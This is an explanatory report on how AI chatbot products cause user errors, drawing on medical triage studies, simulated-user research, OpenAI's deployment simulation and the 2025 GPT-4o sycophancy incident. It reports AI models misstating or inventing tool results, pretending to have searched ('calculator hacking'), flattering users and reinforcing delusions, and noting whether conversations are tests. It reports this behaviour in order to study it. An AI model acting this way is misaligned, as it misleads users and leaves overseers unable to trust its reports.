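Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. According to The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), GPT-4o sent one to the emergency room. It suggested that the other might have a migraine or tension headache, and should rest in a dark, quiet room and consider painkillers.

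Participants also differed in how they used the chatbot. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the answers they could get. One trusted the answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another withheld information to test the chatbot's suggestions. A team that had listed only "user believes a false diagnosis" as a possible error would have missed most of these behaviours.

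### Newer models

The three models in the Oxford study are from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether people using them will also do better.

Tests of newer systems have mostly used written cases without human users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a consumer product OpenAI launched in January 2026. The product recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but rated 52% of the emergencies in the test as less urgent than they were. In borderline cases, its advice often became less urgent if the message mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor, which real users may well mention.

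*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, on the same cases. On four clear emergencies, the models underestimated urgency between 16.7% and 50.0% of the time, depending on the test format. When messages were phrased more naturally and contained few details, errors shifted towards underestimating urgency. A single score from scripted messages is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to people who write in their own way.

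There is better evidence on how to reduce the loss of information from user to model. A chatbot can interview its users, as doctors do, rather than rely on them to know which symptoms matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the referral letter and an interview were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

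*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13,917 people who described their symptoms in the Fitbit app. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a chatbot. One let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Those four were on average 27.6% more accurate. Whether they followed a doctor's standard questions or chose their own made no significant difference.

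But the researchers scored the chatbot's list, not what users concluded from it. They counted a list as accurate if the right diagnosis was among its top five, and the Oxford participants had trouble choosing from even two or three suggestions. Interviewing users probably reduces how much relevant information they leave out, but this experiment provides no evidence that it helps them choose among the chatbot's suggestions.

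In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, the senior author, Adam Mahdi, compares testing AI on diverse, real users to clinical trials of new medicines. The Oxford researchers collected all their data in under eight weeks, which weakens a possible objection from developers that models change too quickly for such testing. They paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. Writing the scenarios and analysing the answers took more work, but a company could reuse the scenarios and scoring method for its next model.

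### Replacing people with language models

Even so, having a language model play the user is much cheaper. A simulated user receives a description of a person and a task, then exchanges messages with the product being tested. A team can run thousands of these conversations overnight. The results are useful only if the simulated users behave enough like people.

Bean and colleagues repeated their Oxford experiment with a language model in place of each human participant, for 300 conversations in total. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best response 57.3% of the time, well above the human results. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the best response or none did.

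Simulated users that score too high can still be useful if they do worse on the scenarios that people find harder. The researchers tested this with a regression. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people did too. For choosing a response, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming a condition, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation did not predict which scenarios people would get wrong.

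### Lost in Simulation

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for customer service. It used τ-Bench, a standard test in which an AI agent handles requests such as returning an order. The agent succeeds if it makes exactly the right changes to the shop's database and gives the customer all the information requested.

The researchers first ran each retail task five times, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then selected 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, from those that never succeeded to those that always did. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each tried four of the tasks with the same agent. The researchers measured the average gap between human and simulated results:

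gap = Σ *w*ᵢ × |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

Here *h*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated customers at difficulty level *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that level's share of the human attempts.

The agent succeeded with American participants 45.2% of the time, close to the overall simulated success rate of 50%, which was set by design when the tasks were selected. The average gap at each level of simulated success was larger, at 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it never succeeded with simulated customers, and with only 39.0% of people on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

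The first of these differences may be partly due to chance. A task that usually fails can easily fail five times in a row, and would then do better in any later test, even with simulated customers. The second difference is harder to explain by chance. GPT-4o's average success rate on all the retail tasks was about 68%, so a repeat of the moderately difficult tasks should, if anything, have gone better.

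The simulation also represented some people better than others:

| American participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The difference in success rates remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the group with the lower rate had only 22 members. A company that tested only on simulated customers would not have known that its product worked less well for some users.

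The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. The same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A team that switches simulators between tests could mistake the resulting change for an improvement in its product.

The most important result for anticipating use errors is that failures were more often attributed to the user alone when the user was a real person. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and attributed 62.2% of the former and 40.0% of the latter to the user alone. People were ambiguous, misunderstood things or did only part of what the task required. Simulated customers followed their instructions more precisely, and were about twice as likely as people to be polite or ask a question in a given message. Testing with simulated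 customers therefore tends to expose the agent's errors but hide those that users would make.

### Simulated users who know too much

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied how users react when an AI disagrees with them. Huang took real ChatGPT conversations in which the user stated a position and the AI clearly challenged or endorsed it. Language models then wrote simulated versions of the user's next message, and another model judged whether each real and simulated message disputed what the AI had said.

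Real users who replied did so after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, did so 27.1% of the time in both cases. It reacted mainly to whether the AI was right:

| Situation | Real users: AI right | Real users: AI wrong | Simulator: AI right | Simulator: AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI challenged the user | 19% | 24% | 21% | 49% |
| AI endorsed the user's position | 7% | 12% | 16% | 58% |

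In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the AI agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulator meant to imitate that user explained why the argument was wrong.

This is a serious problem for tests of overreliance, which need users who may not recognise a false answer. A simulated doctor who knows that a drug is dangerous may object to a summary that a tired human would accept, making the product seem safer than it is. The simulator's behaviour is similar to the curse of knowledge in designers, although Huang did not measure what the simulator or the users knew.

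Showing the simulator examples of real replies didn't help. When told to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the AI agreed, it corrected its own position less often but disputed false challenges almost as often as before. Another OpenAI model and two Claude models reacted to disagreement more as people do, but they disputed the AI's statements much too often overall. Language models judged all the messages, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but simulators differ enough that a team should check the one it plans to use.

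### When simulators agree

A team might run several simulators and trust the results they agree on. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, tested this idea by using six language models to predict how people in 12 countries had answered 60 opinion survey questions. The models shared 58% of the variation in their errors, so they often agreed on a wrong answer.

Much of this shared error was the same for every country, so it cancelled out when Zerhoudi compared two countries. Disagreement between the models was also a better warning of error in these comparisons than in estimates for single countries. This suggests that simulated users might be better at showing which of two designs causes more errors than at estimating how many errors either will cause.

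Of the comparisons between countries that could be settled either way, 63.7% still missed the true difference by more than ten percentage points. Errors cancel only if they affect both sides of a comparison equally. Huang's simulator disputed endorsements far too often but challenges only slightly too often, so it completely missed the difference between them. A new warning in the patient-summary tool could likewise affect simulated doctors differently from human ones.

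### Simulators based on human data

Data from real people can improve simulators. In Zerhoudi's study, correcting the predictions with survey results from seven countries reduced the average error in the other five from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The correction helped most on questions where the models had been wrong by a similar amount in every country.

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, used recorded conversations instead. Their program, Calibrated User Embeddings (CUE), represents a person's style and behaviour as a list of numbers and turns them into written instructions for a simulated user. To train it, they compared what people had written with what ordinary simulators wrote at the same point in the conversation. This helped the program identify simulators' habits that people don't share, such as cooperating too readily.

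They compared the results with 483 customer service conversations in which people had used an agent based on GPT-5.2. The agent had succeeded in 61% of them. The table shows how far the simulated success rates were from this figure:

| Model playing the user | Ordinary simulator | With CUE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 points | 32 to 35 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 points | 9 to 10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 points | 12 points |

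CUE helped one model considerably, made no real difference to another and made the third worse. It generally did better than other methods of giving simulated users a personality. With Gemini, it also brought the share of failures due to the user closer to the human results. For an error list, that share matters more than the overall success rate.

The study also found that ordinary simulators sounded less human than several of the alternatives but often predicted the agent's success better. A designer who chooses a simulator because a few of its conversations are convincing could therefore easily choose the wrong one. It is better to have people and simulated users do the same tasks and compare the results task by task.

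Simulated users are already useful for finding faults in the product. They can run through hundreds of tasks before a person does and reveal, for example, that the agent cancels the wrong order or gets stuck in a loop. Once the team has fixed these faults, it can use its limited time with people to look for use errors. It can add use errors from the simulated conversations to its list as suggestions, but it should not use the simulation to estimate how common they are.

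### What good tests still miss

Most participants in tests have little to lose. The people in the Oxford study did not have the symptoms they asked about, and the researchers acknowledge that real symptoms might bring stress and urgency. The SymptomAI study avoided this problem by recruiting people with symptoms of their own, and it contacted them again two weeks later. But only 1,228 of the 13,917 (9%) reported a diagnosis from a health professional, so nobody knows how accurate the advice was for most of them.

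Tests also end too early to catch some errors. The man in Illingworth's article ate sodium bromide for three months. A test in which people asked about cutting down on salt would probably have ended once they had read the answer, before anyone bought anything. Asking participants what they would do next, and what they would do if that seemed to work, might have revealed the danger.

A doctor who checks summaries carefully in a short test, knowing that somebody is watching, may stop doing so once accurate summaries have become routine. A hospital could measure this by testing a group of doctors before a pilot and again after two or three months of use, with new invented patients and the same kinds of planted mistakes. If the doctors missed more mistakes the second time, the first results would be too optimistic.

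Finally, participants usually do the tasks the team has chosen, so a test can't reveal errors in uses the team didn't consider. The team can discover some of the more common ones by leaving part of each session free for participants to try whatever they like, and by recruiting some people who have no connection with the intended use. But if one user in a thousand would think of a particular use, the chance that at least one of 15 participants tries it is about 1.5%.

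## Using records of real use to predict what the next release will meet

Once people are using a product, its designers can replace some of their guesses with records. Stored conversations show what people use the product for, how they word their requests and what they leave out, including uses nobody would have thought to test. Suppose the hospital has run its patient-summary tool on two wards for three months. The records might show that a fifth of requests are for something other than a summary, such as a letter to the family, and that doctors open the source of a statement in only one summary out of ten. The team can then analyse letters as a separate task, and it no longer has to guess how often doctors fail to check the source.

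A team listing the errors to expect in its next release has records of use only from earlier versions. OpenAI has tried to address this by replaying old conversations through the new model.

### Deployment simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps:

1. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying information. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, which removes the model's original reply and everything that followed.
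2. The new model writes its own reply to that message.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions that a language model will use to recognise each kind. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, the team applies the same instructions to the new model's real replies and compares the results with the forecasts.

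Because the users' messages are real, the team doesn't have to imagine what people might ask. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and it is less likely to detect this when the messages are real. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of conventional tests.

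Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites, and an unreleased model could do damage if it repeated those actions. OpenAI therefore has a second language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. In a trial on its employees' coding work, another model was given a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, once the imitating model could consult the original files and earlier tool responses.

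### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment and inventing facts, and compared the forecasts with two alternatives. One used OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts, hand-picked because they had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each behaviour would remain as common as it was with the previous model.

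The simulation was clearly better than the difficult prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Of the 13 comparable cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Three of the prompts' six failures concerned extremist content. Neither the old nor the new model had produced any in response to the prompts, so there was no predicted direction. The difference is smaller when smaller changes are included, with the simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

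Predicting the rates was harder. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but some were much further off. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from the previous model's rate of 11.0 would have given a much better estimate.

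Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation did no better than that assumption. It was better for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. This is somewhat reassuring for a team mainly worried about sudden changes, but it can't know in advance which behaviours will change.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the users' messages were the ones it had actually received, any remaining difference from its real replies had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors came from there. Without those errors, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the simulation ran on different software from the live service, a mismatch they say they have since corrected.

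To their credit, they also registered their forecasts publicly, though the timing could have been stricter. They filed the first set before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they filed a revised set from an improved simulation, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The original forecasts did not reliably beat either alternative. They analysed the two earlier releases in the comparison only in retrospect.

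### A model's misbehaviour and a user's error

Several of the behaviours could easily lead a user into error. The table gives their rates per 100,000 replies:

| What the model does | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents the results of its tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presents information as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
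| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Encourages harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The method's best result is in the first row, where it predicted a threefold rise that no earlier record would have suggested. But every figure in the table, forecast or real, counts only what the model wrote, so the table doesn't show whether the user believed it, checked it or did anything about it.

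The difference matters whenever a new model changes how people behave. Suppose a replay shows that the hospital's new model omits an allergy in 1 summary in 200, compared with 1 in 50 for the old model. If doctors still overlook half of the omissions, the rate of use errors falls from 1 summary in 100 to 1 in 400. If the better summaries lead doctors to check less and overlook nine omissions in ten, the rate falls only to about 1 in 220. The hospital can't learn from the replay which to expect, because the doctors in the records were reacting to the old summaries. It still needs a test in which doctors read summaries with planted mistakes.

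Step 1 of deployment simulation also deletes the most useful evidence about users, which is what they wrote after reading the old model's reply. These messages may show that a user misunderstood the reply, so a team has to analyse whole conversations to find use errors.

### Finding misjudgements in private conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, so a company can't simply have its staff read the records. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used a tool called Clio to study 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. A small language model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest on a four-level scale for the risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and checked for signs of actual distortion.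 It then wrote a short description of each relevant conversation. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group without quoting anyone at length.

About 1 in 2,100 conversations (0.048%) contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Some of these users believed in elaborate conspiracies against them and appeared to have cancelled subscriptions, sent confrontational messages or ended relationships as a result. Most still expressed their belief rather than regret.

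In conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common cause was Claude agreeing too readily with what the user already thought. The next most common was false precision about things nobody could know, while outright invention was rare. A team whose error list included only "user believes a false statement by the AI" would have missed the most common pattern, in which the user makes the false statement and the AI confirms it.

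The study probably underestimates the rate, because it counted a conversation only if the user revealed the belief in it, and so missed anyone who accepted a false answer without comment. The model's ratings were also approximate. Over 95% were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The study is therefore better evidence that this error occurs, and of how it develops, than of how common it is.

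Records can also show when people check less. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations from one week. In about one in eight, Claude produced an output such as a document, app or code. Users in these conversations gave more detailed instructions, but the share who checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower than in other conversations, and the share who pointed out missing context was 5.2 points lower.

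One explanation is that users assume work that looks finished doesn't need checking. But these users may have tested the code elsewhere or shown the document to a colleague, and accuracy may matter less for some of these tasks. Of the 24 behaviours that Anthropic associates with using AI well, 13 take place outside the chat window. If a hospital adds "doctor does not check a well-formatted letter" to its list on this evidence, it should treat that entry as a prediction to test.

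### Why complaints are a poor guide

Many companies look for problems in users' complaints and ratings, but *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* suggests that these miss most failed conversations. Potts and Sudhof had a language model examine 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it found failures in 63% of them. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. In another 12%, the user reacted to every failure, and in the remaining 9%, to only some. A company that relied on users' reactions would therefore have noticed between 12% and 21% of the failed conversations.

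One of the most common patterns was what Potts and Sudhof call the confidence trap, in which the user goes along with a mistake that the AI has presented as certain. This is overreliance, but there is often little evidence that the user accepted the mistake. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so the only possible sign of acceptance was that they didn't reply. A person who leaves after a wrong answer may have believed it, or may have recognised it as nonsense and gone to a search engine.

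Because the chatbots in those records are old, the researchers gave 2,000 of the original single messages to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to see whether the pattern persists. Failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of those left would still have been invisible. Visible failures were most typical of software development, where users are often experts and can easily notice when a program doesn't run. A team whose users can't easily test an answer can expect fewer complaints for the same number of mistakes.

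Ratings can even be higher for conversations that harmed the user. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with signs that the user had adopted a false belief received a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who had sent messages written by Claude and regretted it gave lower ratings than average, presumably because they had noticed the harm.

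Reading conversations for failures can show a team what to fix. *EduWild* (2026) collected 1,726 real conversations between adult learners and 217 chatbots that teachers had set up. Its analysis of 900 of them found that the chatbots failed to follow the teacher's plan or limits more often than they gave incorrect content. Someone listing errors in advance might well have started with wrong answers. The chatbots also overloaded learners, for example by asking several questions at once.

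The researchers then built software around the chatbots to prevent the failures they had found. In a study with 200 people, the average number of targeted failures per conversation fell by 65.2%. The participants were role-playing as learners, so they may have behaved differently from people taking a real course, and the study counted the chatbots' failures but did not measure learning. The project still includes every step a product team needs, which are listing failures from real conversations, making a change to prevent them and testing that change.

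### Incident reports

Incident reports often contain information that conversation records lack. The physicians who treated a man for bromide poisoning knew what he had bought, how long he had eaten it and what it did to him, but they never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. OpenAI's records might have contained the conversation, but probably not what happened over the next three months. Neither source would have been enough to work out exactly where the error began.

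A company can ask people who report harm to share their conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) used transcripts that 19 people had submitted after relatively severe delusional episodes involving chatbots. It found that false beliefs grew over long conversations as the user and the chatbot reinforced each other. This pattern would be hard to find with deployment simulation, which regenerates only one reply at a time. A sample of 19 people who came forward can't show how common such episodes are, but one credible case is enough for a team to add an error to its list.

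The hospital could make its own reports more useful by storing the summary and the model's version with each one, and by asking the doctor what they saw, what they took it to mean and what they did next. An ordinary report is most likely to leave out what the doctor took it to mean. For incidents at other organisations, the team can consult public collections such as the one RiskLens searches.

When the team receives a report of an incident, it has to describe the incident broadly enough to cover similar cases. "User eats sodium bromide" is too narrow, since the next person will probably misapply something else. "User applies an answer about one purpose to another" is more useful, and it suggests having the chatbot ask what the answer is for.

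Reports will always be incomplete. In the hospital comparison mentioned earlier, reporting systems detected only about 6% of harmful events. The number of reports is therefore a poor basis for ranking errors, but a single report of serious harm is a good reason to search the conversation records for similar cases.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had tests, expert opinion and data from real use on the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and the three disagreed. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) is an unusually open account of what happened. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

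The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

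As described earlier, OpenAI gave more weight to a trial in which users liked the update than to the doubts of some expert testers. The testers had not specifically reported flattery, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Results from automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour were also generally good. Safety tests focused on harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a problem that affected people acting in good faith.

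OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early use and users' feedback had shown that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Flattery causes a use error because people treat agreement as evidence. Suppose someone is 60% sure of a false idea and assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. After the chatbot has agreed three times, that person should be 92% sure by the rules of probability. But if the chatbot agrees with everything, its agreement is not evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues formally that even a person who reasons correctly from confirming evidence becomes more certain of a wrong idea without getting closer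 to the truth. An online experiment, in which people tried to discover a rule with the help of an AI, supported the argument.

This also explains why the trial with users led OpenAI to the wrong conclusion. Users misled by the model had no way of knowing it, and people who feel validated are likely to press thumbs-up. The users' approval showed that they liked the model, but OpenAI took it as evidence that the model was good for them.

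### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a company gives the new version to a small share of users, watches what happens, and extends it to more people only if the results are acceptable. This limits how many people an unforeseen error can harm. If the company chooses the first group at random, it can also compare that group with users who still have the old version.

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update in stages, but the stages did little to catch the problem. The small trial measured ratings, preferences and patterns of use, none of which could reveal that people were being misled. The full release then took only two days, and OpenAI spent two days monitoring it closely after everyone had the new version. OpenAI has since said that it will sometimes add an earlier stage, in which volunteers try a model and give direct feedback, and that it would block a release over problems with a model's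 behaviour even when the numbers look good.

A small release stage can miss a rare error, just as a small test can. If an error harms 1 user in 10,000, even a stage with 30,000 users has a 5% chance of including no case, and somebody still has to recognise any case that occurs.

A short stage can also end before slow harm appears, so the team needs to track earlier warning signs. For the patient-summary tool, these could include how often pharmacists stop a prescription because of an allergy, and how long doctors spend on a summary before prescribing. The team should decide before the stage begins which results would stop the release, because a worrying number is easy to explain away when the next stage is already scheduled.

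### First releases and changing users

A team about to launch its first product has no conversations to replay, but public collections can partly fill the gap. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the same collection of 2023 and 2024 conversations that Potts and Sudhof used. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent records. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would show more of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, only modestly better than guessing.

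No records exist of doctors using the hypothetical summary tool, but the hospital has records from before it, such as past prescribing errors and the questions doctors phone in to the pharmacy at night. These can show which facts doctors most often need and miss, but not what doctors will do once a machine writes the summary.

Even a company with millions of conversations has to assume that its next users will resemble its last ones. In OpenAI's data, rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, so Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available. Even those won't include the new uses that new abilities will attract. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year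 earlier.

The records also leave out some users and conversations. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving its models, and excluded business customers and any conversation with an attached file. These limits are sensible, and the first protects privacy, but the forecasts don't cover errors that people make with uploaded contracts or test results.

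OpenAI also does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT was handling about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to figures cited by Potts and Sudhof. At that volume, a behaviour just below the limit would occur almost 13,000 times a day.

The most serious objection to learning from real use is that somebody may be harmed before the team learns anything. At least eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and harmed children (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

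How much a team can leave to monitoring therefore depends on how much harm the error could do. If doctors find the summaries too long, the hospital can safely learn this from the first month's records and then shorten the summaries. A missed penicillin allergy could kill the first patient it affects, so the hospital has to test for that error with invented patients before doctors use the tool for real ones.
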